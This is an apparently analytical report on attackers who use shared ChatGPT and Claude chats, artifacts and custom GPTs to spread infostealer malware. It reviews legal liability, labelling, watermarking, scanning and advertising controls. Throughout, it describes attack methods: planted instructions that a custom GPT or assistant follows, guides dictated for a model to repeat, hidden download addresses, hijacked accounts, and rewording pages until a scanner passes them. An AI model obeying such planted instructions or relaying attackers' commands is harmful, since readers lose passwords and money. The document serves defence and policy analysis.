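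Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for its AI's statements. He also cites a Frankfurt ruling that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamm appeal court judgment about a chatbot on a beauty clinic's website. The defendant in Hamm was the clinic. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court attributed the chatbot's answers to the business that used it, so the judgment doesn't settle what a model's maker is liable for. The judgment also isn't final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

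In Hamburg and Munich, people whom an AI had wrongly described won orders to stop the false statements. German courts can make such an order even if the defendant was not careless. Ruth wants damages for money she lost by believing a false statement, so she would also have to show fault and find a rule that covers that kind of loss. Her contract with the provider of her own assistant might supply one, but she probably has no contract covering a stranger's shared chat.

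### Whether stolen cryptocurrency counts as damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that people use online. It also prevents companies from excluding this liability in their terms of use. Such an exclusion could have been a problem for Ruth in California.

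The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, but the *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853 des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026), a correction in the EU's Official Journal, changed the date. Older software remains under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it, and adding a major new model might well count as a substantial modification.

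A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. An assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a web page could fail this test, especially if its maker has known about the weakness for years. Ruth might also find the defect easier to prove, because courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

The thief's role wouldn't reduce the provider's liability, because Article 13 rules out a reduction when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. One example in the directive is hackers who exploit a weakness in a product's security. This is a clear advantage for Ruth over American law, though her own carelessness could still reduce her award.

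However, the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, much as the American court did with the mushroom book.

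A provider would compare the malicious guide to the horseradish column. The comparison is fairly good for a shared chat but weaker for Ruth's assistant, because she can criticise how the software works as well as the text. Unlike a newspaper, the assistant can be tricked into changing its advice while somebody is reading it.

Ruth's biggest problem is the type of loss. The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. An infostealer copies passwords without destroying them, and the directive distinguishes data leaks from the destruction of data. The thief also moved her cryptocurrency to another wallet without damaging it. A court would probably call this a pure economic loss, which can't create liability by itself under the directive.

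The fake wallet programs that AMOS and MacSync install might give her a way around this. If replacing the real program with a fake counts as destroying data, Ruth could claim the resulting material losses, and argue that they include the cryptocurrency she lost by typing her seed phrase into the fake. A court might reject this argument as strained, since the deleted program was worth little and she could download it again for free. She would have a simpler claim for the cost of restoring private files that the malware had corrupted.

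Ruth also depends on Germany to put the directive into national law, because she can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. The deadline is 9 December 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), the Bundestag held its first reading of the bill on 4 March, and the law is planned to take effect on the deadline. In *Product liability extended*, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) expect people to become more willing to sue. People may sue more over injuries, but most infostealer victims would still not have suffered a type of damage that the law recognises.

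The Commission had also proposed a directive to help victims of AI prove carelessness under national law, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Payment-fraud rules that charge platforms

Under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, the bank would refund the customer and could then recover the money from the platform that carried the fraud.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), payment providers will have to refund customers whom a fraudster tricked into approving a payment by posing as the provider's employee, if the customers report the fraud to the police and the provider. Under the political deal of November 2025, a platform will in turn be liable to payment providers if it knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

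This makes losses as small as Ruth's worth pursuing, because a bank can add up thousands of refunds and afford the lawyers. It also gives platforms a financial reason to act on reports.

But the refund is for people who thought they were dealing with their bank, whereas the attackers in these cases posed as Apple, Anthropic or a cruise line. Ruth also didn't approve a payment, and her loss came from a cryptocurrency wallet, not a bank account. If the thief had used her stolen passwords to empty her bank account, she could usually demand a refund for an unauthorised payment, as she can under current law. It is doubtful whether her bank could then recover that money from an AI company.

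The advertising rules have a similar gap. Major platforms and search engines will be allowed to show financial services ads only from authorised firms, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. That restriction wouldn't cover an ad for a disk-cleaning guide or a copy of Claude Code, because neither is a financial service.

The regulation isn't law yet. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The European Parliament still has to approve the text. Ecovis, in *RegRally Insights* (2026), expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication, which would be late 2028 at the earliest.

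### The United Kingdom

If Ruth lived in Leeds, a regulator would be more likely than a court to deal with the shared chat. The Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on online services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine services that breach them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

In an open letter of November 2024, Ofcom said that the Act covers services that let users share a chatbot's output with other users or build chatbots for them. Shared chats and custom GPTs fit that description. Ofcom also said that an AI tool that searches several websites counts as a search service, so the Act can cover some answers that attackers manipulate with planted text.

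Fraud is a priority offence under the UK's Online Safety Act, and a guide that tricks people into installing password-stealing malware probably amounts to fraud. Since March 2025, services that host users' content have had to take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering such material, even if nobody has reported it, and to remove it quickly once they know about it. The first duty goes further than the hosting rules in the EU's Digital Services Act. A provider that let people publish a guide its own model had flagged as a scam would have some trouble showing that it had taken proportionate steps.

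A separate duty, which fits the method of these attacks even better, will require the largest search engines and social networks to stop fraudulent paid advertisements from reaching their users. This would put pressure on Google, whose ads led to most of the malicious chats. But the duty can't take effect until Ofcom issues a code of practice. Ofcom's 2025 timetable left consultation on that code until 2026, so the duty probably won't apply before 2027.

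The Act doesn't let Ruth sue over a breach of these duties. For the shared chat, she would have to claim negligence. The UK kept the EU's older hosting exemption after Brexit, and like the DSA's exemption, it ends when the host knows about the content.

Unlike German negligence law, English law has let people recover a financial loss caused by careless advice since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), if the adviser took responsibility for the advice. Ruth could argue that the provider took responsibility for her own assistant's answer by selling her the assistant to answer her questions. But the claim in *Hedley Byrne* itself failed because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility", and a provider would point to its own warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Modern consumer law lets judges ignore an unfair disclaimer, so this warning might not defeat her claim.

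Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim, and technology companies pay none of it. The scheme might help someone who made a bank transfer to a fake customer-service line. It doesn't cover cryptocurrency that a thief takes from the victim's own wallet.

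## Labels that say where an output came from, and what readers infer from them

A label could help Ruth while she was still deciding whether to trust the page, whereas even a successful lawsuit would come long after the thief had taken her cryptocurrency. Since August 2026, the EU and California have required AI companies to mark some of what their systems produce. Most of these marks record only that an AI made the content. In the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude, the content often did come from an AI, and the attacker wanted readers to know that.

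### How the marks work

A Content Credential is a signed note attached to a file. It follows a standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The program that makes an image records where it came from, computes a mathematical fingerprint of the image and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has changed the image or the note. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude attaches such a note to PNG, JPG and SVG files. The note records that Claude made or processed the file and contains no information about the user.

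The signature exposes tampering, but people can still delete the whole note. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges that taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove it. According to TechInformed, C2PA's remedy is to add an invisible watermark to the image or keep a fingerprint of it, so that a checker can find a copy of the note stored elsewhere.

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so there is no separate note to delete. A language model writes roughly one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a dull sky. A random number normally settles the choice, but a watermarking system uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can test whether the words match it more often than chance would explain. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text,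 a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A simplified calculation shows why a watermark is easier to detect in longer text. Suppose each free choice is between two equally likely words. Text written without the key would match it at any one choice half the time, at both of two choices a quarter of the time, and at all of 20 choices only about once in a million times. Twenty matches in a row are therefore much stronger evidence of a watermark than two, which are almost no evidence. Real watermarks are messier because the candidate words are rarely equally likely and later editing removes some of the matches.

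Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the work on the EU's code for marking AI content, gave the minimum length for marking text as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. A full guide to clearing disk space might reach that length, but a one-line command would not.

Visible labels are simpler. They are words or an icon that the reader can see, such as the notice above a shared chat.

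None of these marks helps once the reader copies a command into Terminal. The visible notice stays on the web page. A Content Credential belongs to a file, not to text on the clipboard. A watermark stays in copied text, but a command has almost no room for one because changing a word would usually break it, and Terminal doesn't check for watermarks anyway.

Ordinary readers can't yet check the rest of the guide for a watermark either. Anthropic has a free checker for files, but it offers its text detector only to some companies and to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups.

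### When a true label helps the attacker

OpenAI could have added a watermark and a large "AI-generated" icon to the fake Atlas guide, and both would probably have been correct. But like the notice already above the guide, they would have supported what the attacker wanted people to believe, that ChatGPT had explained how to install OpenAI's own browser, without revealing that a stranger had supplied the command.

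Labelling rules are mostly designed for cases where knowing that something came from an AI should make people trust it less. If a photograph shows a politician taking a bribe, an "AI-generated" label is a good reason to doubt it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that people should know when they are dealing with an AI so that they don't rely on it too much. But plenty of people trust ChatGPT more than an unknown website for help with a computer, so for them the same label is a reason to trust the output.

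Official-looking marks could make this worse. Uuk reports that Ashley Casovan, of the privacy association IAPP, predicts people will move from judging for themselves whether something is AI-generated to seeing a verified symbol. A hurried reader could easily think the symbol means somebody has verified the advice, when the provider has verified only its origin.

Anthropic says a watermark can show that Claude was probably involved at some point, but can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Moonlock is right that attackers got Claude to repeat their prepared guides, those guides might carry hardly any watermark, even though the shared page would present every word as Claude's answer. This is because a model makes few choices of its own when it repeats a text.

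If a long answer from a model that watermarks its output has almost no watermark, somebody may have dictated the text to the model. The weak watermark could be a useful clue for the provider, but the answer may also be full of facts or code, which leave little room for a watermark. The provider has better evidence because it can compare the answer with what the user typed.

### A record of who steered the answer

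A more useful record would describe the attacker's part in the conversation. AI companies already hold most of the necessary information.

Companies that host shared chats know when the sharer's account was opened and what they have checked about its owner. On the shared Claude chats, a label such as "The person sharing this chose the name 'Apple Support', and Anthropic has not checked it" would have turned the attackers' most convincing detail into a warning.

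They also know which messages are missing, and a shared page could show how many it leaves out. Some messages were missing from the Atlas chat, for example. Missing messages are weak evidence of deception on their own, because honest people leave things out too, often for privacy.

Readers especially need to know about hidden instructions. Visitors to the custom GPT "Plus 5.6" needed to know that a stranger had written instructions for it and that its false outage notice followed them almost word for word.

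The most useful part of the record would be text that the assistant repeated from the user, especially web addresses. If an attacker registered a malicious site last week, its address can't be in the model's training data. It must have come from a message, an uploaded file, a hidden instruction or a web page that the model read. The provider can search all of these and mark the address on the shared page as the sharer's own. This would work even if the model had written every sentence around the command, so the provider wouldn't have to settle the dispute over who wrote the December 2025 guides. Attackers often scramble the address, but the provider can unscramble it before searching for a match.

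In an invented example, Lena writes 60 words of advice on watering cacti, in four steps. She pastes it into an assistant and asks it to repeat the steps exactly when she next asks about cactus care. When she does, the assistant repeats her steps and adds a 12-word closing sentence. Lena shares only that question and its answer, under the name "Desert Plant Society", from an account she opened two days earlier.

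| Part of the shared page | With an "AI-generated" label | With a record of who steered the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Desert Plant Society" | No information | The sharer chose this name. Nobody has checked it. The account is less than a month old. |
| The question | No information | The sharer left out an earlier message and the reply to it. |
| The four steps, 60 words | AI-generated | The assistant copied these word for word from the sharer's message. |
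| The closing sentence, 12 words | AI-generated | The assistant wrote this. |

Lena recommends this watering schedule, but the first label would lead a reader to think the recommendation comes from an assistant with a wide knowledge of botany. Her advice may be excellent, and the second label doesn't imply otherwise, but it lets the reader judge the advice as a stranger's.

Hardly anyone would read four annotations, so the page would need one plain sentence at the top, such as "The person who shared this chat wrote most of this answer." A link could lead to the details, which could also be provided in a form that software can read. Security filters, which now rate a shared chat by its domain, could then treat a command that the owner of a two-day-old account supplied differently from the rest of chatgpt.com.

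A private conversation has no sharer to describe, so the record would have to cover the sources the assistant used. Google could have told Rivlin, next to the cruise line's phone number, that the number came from a message board and not from Royal Caribbean. Gemini could have marked the false security warning as part of the email. AI answers often link to their sources, but a reader in a hurry won't open the links and is more likely to see a note beside the number.

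### Privacy and evasion

People share chats about illnesses, debts and divorces, sometimes to get advice from strangers, and many would stop if the page showed who they were. A good record can avoid most of this exposure by showing the account's age only as a broad range, the number of missing messages but not their contents, and the existence of hidden instructions but not their text. Marking copied text reveals little, since the text is already on the page.

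Whether to include an account number is a harder decision. If every shared chat carried a fixed code for the account behind it, filters could connect a new chat with one that spread malware yesterday. Strangers could also connect a person's question about depression with the CV that person shared for a job application. Providers could keep the code private and match the chats themselves, but outsiders would have to trust them to do it.

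The new laws also limit the use of personal information. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking concerns how content was made, not who made it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. California generally bars a provider's checking tool from revealing personal information it finds in a file without the person's express consent, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Neither rule seems to prevent a company from showing an account's age on a shared page as a security measure, though in the EU the company would need a separate justification under data protection law.

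Attackers would adapt to such a record. They could buy or hijack old accounts, whose age would mislead readers into trusting them. They could also exploit a "verified" badge. In November 2022, shortly after Twitter began selling its blue check marks, somebody bought one for an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. It would be safer to show only facts that call for caution, such as an unverified name, and leave out anything that looks like approval.

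Attackers could also reword their guide so that it no longer matched what they had typed, but they can't change the download address, because it has to work. They could hide it behind a link to a respectable service, as several attackers did in 2026, but that link would still have come from them. A larger problem is that honest users constantly paste links into conversations. Readers would soon ignore warnings that appeared on every link, so a provider would have to reserve them for commands and downloads.

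### What people notice and what they follow

Any label depends on readers noticing it and drawing the right conclusion. Researchers have studied parts of this, though mostly in other settings.

People are fairly good at reading a simple web address when asked to. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2020) asked participants to identify the owners of various addresses. Participants were right for 93% of the genuine addresses but only 40% of those designed to mislead. This skill doesn't protect anyone from a malicious shared chat, because the chat's address is genuine.

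People may not look at the address unless asked. In *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 people a series of real and fake websites. Nearly a quarter ignored the address bar and the browser's other security signs, even though they knew some of the sites were fake. The study is small and old, and browsers have changed a great deal since, but people at home trying to fix a full disk have even less reason to look.

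The evidence on whether people prefer advice from an AI is mixed. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice and let them guess again. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people.

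*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people, in which identical medical advice was presented as the work of a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. Participants found the advice less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when they thought an AI had been involved.

The subject may explain the difference. Many people want a human to consider their symptoms, but few want one to deal with a full disk. If so, computer problems are closer to the weight-guessing task, and an AI company's name would help the attacker. This is a guess, because neither study involved technical support.

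The style of an answer may matter as much as its label. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), by Shekar, Pataranutaporn, Sarabu and colleagues, describes a study in which 300 people without medical training rated answers from doctors and from a language model. They couldn't reliably tell the two apart, and they rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate answers. Readers would probably trust a tidy, confident malicious guide in the same way, with or without a label.

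Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the argument was.

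The phrase "expert AI model" may have made that label more flattering than a plain one. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to research in which people engage significantly less with media once they know AI made it. Both findings could be right, because someone may scroll past an AI-made picture and still follow an AI's instructions for fixing a laptop.

Well-designed warnings about a specific danger work better than labels. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings that people saw in ordinary use. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates, and 70% of Chrome's. The browsers' users differ, so design may not explain the whole gap. Still,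 most people stop when they see a full-page warning that a site is dangerous.

A warning's position also affects how well it works. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested phishing warnings on 701 people. Warnings beside the suspicious link prevented more clicks than a banner across the top of the email. The most effective version disabled the link, so people had to go through the warning to reach the site. The equivalent in a shared chat would be a warning on the "Copy" button of a command the sharer had supplied. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead relied on notices at the top of the page.

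None of these studies used a shared AI chat, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Researchers could easily run one by putting the same harmless command on a shared chat and on an unknown website, varying the notice above it, and counting how many people paste it. This would measure how much more likely the provider's name makes people to paste the command. It would also show whether the notice "the person who shared this chat supplied this command" stops more people than "AI-generated".

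### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies whose AI systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the code adds no duties beyond the Act's. Anthropic is one of about 190 signatories. Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so companies have to combine several.

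In these attacks, the marking duty probably doesn't cover the malicious command, which is the dangerous part of the page. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code and scripts, as well as very short outputs, and the command is likely to qualify under both exemptions. They also exempt output that merely reproduces existing content or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied, so a guide that an attacker dictated word for word may not need a mark. The exemptions are sensible for their intended purpose, since a watermark could break a program and a spell-checked letter is still its author's work.

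Companies must also tell people when they are interacting with an AI. This requirement doesn't cover the reader of a shared chat, because the guidelines exclude cases where another person passes on the AI's output. It applies to custom GPTs, but the victims of "Plus 5.6" had gone looking for ChatGPT and already knew it was an AI.

Those who use AI to publish certain material, including text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, must label it visibly. A company that only hosts the material doesn't have this duty. A guide to clearing a disk probably doesn't count as a matter of public interest, although the Commission's list of such topics does include consumer safety. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt, but the Commission counts any activity that regularly earns money as professional. A career criminal would therefore struggle to claim the exemption.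 If the duty covered his guide, he would have to label it as written by AI, though he would be unlikely to comply.

The Commission comes closest to the real problem in its guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract. Under the guidance, an agent must disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, so that people know who is accountable. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that repeats a stranger's instructions under OpenAI's name, but the guidelines don't extend the rule to that case, and they aren't binding.

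Two other parts of the guidelines could still be useful. Under the first, information that people can easily overlook doesn't count as clear. The small disclaimer on Claude artifacts would have trouble meeting that standard if it applied. The second requires that people who see AI-generated content have a way to check it. Anthropic's restricted text detector fits that requirement poorly, although the company says the restriction is consistent with its commitments under the code and plans to widen access.

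### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and the state rewrote it less than two months later through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 and applied immediately. The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can access in California. The first version covered only producers of systems with more than a million monthly users.

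These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create. The mark identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and it must be extremely hard to remove. The companies must also provide a free tool that reads the mark. SB 1000 dropped an earlier requirement to also offer users a visible label.

The disclosure duties don't apply to text, as the National Law Review points out. They therefore don't cover a shared chat with a malicious command or an assistant's written answer. The Act could cover an AI-generated picture on a fake download page, but the mark would identify only the system that made the picture. From January 2027, large social networks and search engines will also have duties under the Act. Those duties are unlikely to help with shared chats, because the Act doesn't require a mark in text for a search engine to find.

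OpenAI could therefore comply with both laws and still publish the fake Atlas guide as it appeared in 2025, adding only a faint watermark to the sentences around the command.

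## Limits on publishing, finding and advertising AI content

Sharing controls can keep people from reaching a malicious page at all, whereas a label works only if someone reads it. To use a shared chat, an attacker has to open an account, publish the chat, bring people to it and keep it online until visitors paste the command. The AI company can interfere at each step. Search engines and advertising companies influence who finds the page, and browsers and operating systems are the last point where the attack can be stopped.

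### Who can publish, and under what name

Moonlock needed only an email address to open its "Apple Support" account and publish a chat from it. A provider could ask for more before an account's first public link, such as a payment card, a phone number or a week's wait. Anthropic already does this in part. It lists public links for newer artifacts only under its paid plans, but free accounts can still publish chats and the older kind of artifact, made in a chat.

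A week's wait would have been a nuisance for the people behind the "Apple Support" chats, but they could have opened a stock of accounts in advance or used stolen ones. Infostealers collect login cookies, and some of their victims must have a ChatGPT or Claude account with a long, ordinary history. Such an account would pass even an identity check. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would therefore achieve less than it seems to, and it would shut out people who have no documents or don't want an AI company to hold them. A waiting period would burden honest newcomers much less, as long as they can still send a chat to people they name.

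Display names are easier to fix. OpenAI makes shared chats anonymous by default, though some older ones may show the creator's name. Anthropic's email invitations give the sharer's name for a chat and the sharer's email address for an artifact. The address is the better choice because anyone can call an account "Apple Support", but few attackers can send from an apple.com address. Artifact invitations also include a link for reporting them, and once a recipient uses it, the sender can't invite that person by email again.

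A list of reserved company names would have kept "Apple" out of Anthropic's notice, but the malicious command would still have been on the page. The list would also inconvenience a few people with surnames such as Ford or Dell.

### Scanning a chat before it goes public

If Anthropic and OpenAI had checked each chat when the user pressed "Share", Anthropic might have stopped the "Apple Support" chats and OpenAI might have stopped the ones about disk space. But malicious chats are rare, so even a good scanner can block far more harmless chats than malicious ones.

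The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people publish a million chats a month with one assistant, and 100 of them are malicious. A scanner that looks for risky commands blocks 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,900. That is 9,999 harmless chats, or about 105 for every malicious one it blocks. The table compares this scanner with two narrower checks.

| Check (all figures invented) | Malicious chats stopped, out of 100 | Honest chats stopped, out of 999,900 | Malicious share of all chats stopped |
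|---|---|---|---|
| Any risky command | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| A command that hides its download address | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| A hidden address, plus visitors from paid ads | 75 | 1 | 99% |

If an employee needed five minutes to review each flagged chat, the broad check would take about 840 hours a month and the check for hidden addresses would take 15. The narrower checks miss more attacks, but a company could realistically review every chat they flag.

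The last row resembles Trend Micro's recommendation that Anthropic look for shared chats that paid ads link to and that contain Terminal commands, download instructions or other signs of ClickFix. This check only works after publication, because the ads come later. A provider could check for hidden addresses when the user presses "Share" and watch for ad traffic afterwards. Trend Micro also suggested that GitLab, which had hosted the campaign's earlier pages, vet websites that look like phishing or limit how fast people can create them.

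A provider could withhold only the public link to a flagged chat and still let the author invite people by email. A programmer whose chat was flagged by mistake could then show it to a colleague.

Attackers would use the scanner to improve their pages. If a guide is rejected, they can reword it and press "Share" again until it passes, unless the provider counts rejections against the account. They can also move the command to another website, as they did in the LLMShare and "Plus 5.6" attacks.

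Anthropic doesn't allow a public link to an artifact that connects to other websites or includes an uploaded file that hasn't passed a check. The rule on connections probably applies to pages that exchange data with another site. If so, it wouldn't have stopped July's copy of Anthropic's download page, which needed only a button with a link. Neither company's help pages on shared chats mention a scan for dangerous commands.

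### Making commands harder to paste blindly

The shared ChatGPT page about disk space had a one-click copy button. A provider could remove that button from shared pages. It could also keep the button, but unscramble the command and explain beside it that running the command downloads and runs a program from a particular website. In the Claude campaign, that website might have had a carpet cleaner's name, and most readers who saw it would probably not have run the command.

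Removing the copy button would irritate programmers, who often share a chat for its code. The provider could remove it only for visitors who aren't signed in, or add a second button that asks the reader's own assistant about the command. ChatGPT already has most of the features needed for the second button, since a reader can continue a shared chat as a private conversation. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT about the fake Atlas guide, ChatGPT advised against following it. Shared Claude chats are view-only, so a reader would have to paste the command into a new chat.

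Attackers could scramble the command several times or hide its address behind a link to a reputable service. Artifacts are harder to control than chats because the author designs the whole page, including its buttons. The provider would have to stop artifacts from writing to the clipboard without the reader's permission, a protection Tas found missing from ChatGPT's canvas.

### Isolating the code and showing a different address

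Anthropic already runs users' pages on a separate domain, but readers don't see that domain. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the viewer on claude.ai loads each artifact from claudeusercontent.com, inside a sandbox that restricts what the code can do. The browser therefore keeps a stranger's code away from the reader's Claude login. The viewer also blocks downloads that the page starts on its own, and the page can load code from only a handful of other websites.

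These are good protections against malicious code, but they do nothing about laundered trust because the address bar still shows claude.ai. An attacker doesn't need to break out of the sandbox to convince people that Anthropic made the page.

An older Anthropic help page, *Publishing and remixing artifacts*, said that published artifacts would appear on "a separate, public-facing website". By February 2026, attackers' artifacts were appearing on claude.ai. If the earlier website had its own domain, Anthropic gave up the protection that GitHub adopted in 2013.

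A visibly separate domain would mainly hinder attackers who pose as the provider. They would try to register convincing names on the new domain, so the provider should assign random ones.

Honest users' old links could still work, because the provider would redirect them. But people who have learned that real shared chats are on chatgpt.com might take the new address for a phishing site, and OpenAI would have to rewrite its advice to look for chatgpt.com. Some employers would also block the new domain, so their staff couldn't open useful chats shared from outside the organization.

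A provider could also require people to sign in before they view users' pages. Anthropic now requires this for only some artifacts. Most artifacts shared with "Anyone with the link" open without an account, so an ad can lead a stranger straight to the page.

### Keeping shared pages out of search results

In the summer of 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation saw an unticked box marked "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller type that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 public ChatGPT conversations on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025), and some chats that people had made searchable were extremely private. On 31 July, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced the end of the option and wrote that it created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to".

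Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) stresses that users had to choose a chat and then tick a box. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, defends the users who ticked it. The word "discoverable" in the dialog is jargon, and the line below it makes sense only to someone who knows how search engines build their indexes and what an unguessable link is. People also click through dialogs as fast as they can. Hardly anyone would want a private chat on Google, so users had little reason to suspect that the box offered this.

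Willison's argument also applies to the notices on malicious pages. If people misread a sentence about their own secrets, they are unlikely to read "Content is user-generated and unverified" carefully on a stranger's page.

OpenAI removed the box to protect privacy, but this also took away a free way to appear in Google's search results that attackers could have used. By December, attackers were paying for ads. Honest users lost the chance to find a stranger's solution to a rare problem, though Willison thinks very few people wanted to publish one this way.

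Anthropic had a similar leak a year later, although it didn't offer such a box. In late July 2026, at least 200 shared Claude chats appeared in search results, according to TechSpot. Nolan notes that some reportedly contained cryptocurrency wallet keys, which a thief could use without any malware.

Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found that two conflicting instructions were the likely cause. Each shared chat carried a "noindex" instruction, which tells search engines not to list a page. But claude.ai's robots.txt file told search engines not to open shared chats. Google therefore couldn't read the noindex instruction, and it can list a page it hasn't opened if another website links to it.

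MediaPost reports that Anthropic had earlier told Forbes it blocked Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for the search engine. So the block, which Anthropic described as a protection, may have contributed to the leak. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Search Engine Journal checked on 27 July, after the chats had reportedly left the results, and couldn't establish what Google had received before then.

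The fix was incomplete at first. On the same day, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that chats could no longer be found but artifacts still could, including business plans and documents about running a clinical trial. Anthropic now tells users that it can't guarantee every search engine will follow the noindex instruction.

Keeping pages out of search results is worthwhile for privacy, but it doesn't affect attackers who buy ads.

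### Refusing advertisements for shared links

Google and Microsoft could refuse any ad that leads to a shared chat, an artifact or another page a user has published on an AI platform. This would have blocked the main route to the fake Atlas guide, the "Apple Support" chats, the Homebrew guide, the outage notice, "Plus 5.6" and the fake download page advertised on Bing.

Trend Micro recommended that Google apply stricter verification, a milder measure than a ban, to ads that lead to GitLab Pages or to shared chats on AI platforms. But verification does little against hijacked accounts, whereas a ban would work whoever the advertiser is. Trend Micro describes Anthropic's response to its findings but none from Google or GitLab.

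A ban on advertising AI content would have little effect on honest users, because people rarely pay to promote a conversation. Someone who has built a small game as an artifact might want to advertise it, but could put it on their own website first.

The ban would need an accurate list of addresses. The fake outage notice was at an address beginning with chatgpt.com/s/, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* (2026), whereas the addresses of ordinary shared chats begin with chatgpt.com/share/. A rule covering only ordinary shared chats would have missed the notice. OpenAI now also uses chatgpt.com/s/ for shared scheduled tasks. If all users' pages were on one separate domain, a single rule would cover them.

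AI companies can act without waiting for Google. Anthropic, for example, could use the tracking codes in the ads' links to show anyone who arrives from an ad a full-page notice explaining that they have followed an advertisement to a page made by a stranger.

Attackers could get around both measures by advertising their own website that forwards people to the shared chat. But the ad would then show an unfamiliar domain, which Google could judge on its own reputation. Attackers would more likely go back to services such as Medium and Google Sites. A ban on these ads would therefore reduce the abuse of AI companies' names more reliably than it would reduce infections. Individuals can protect themselves more broadly with an ad blocker, which Huntress recommends.

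### Expiry dates

Users can't set an expiry date on a shared ChatGPT link. Claude's unopened email invitations expire after 30 days, but Anthropic mentions no such limit for public links to chats.

An expiry date on shared links would do more for privacy than for security. Huntress notes that these malicious pages may last only hours or days before the provider removes them, so a 30-day limit would seldom matter, and even a one-day limit like Discord's would often come too late. A limit would help someone who shared a chat about an illness two years ago and forgot about it. That person now has to look through the list described in Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats* and turn off each link by hand. But a limit would also break links in forum answers and teaching materials.

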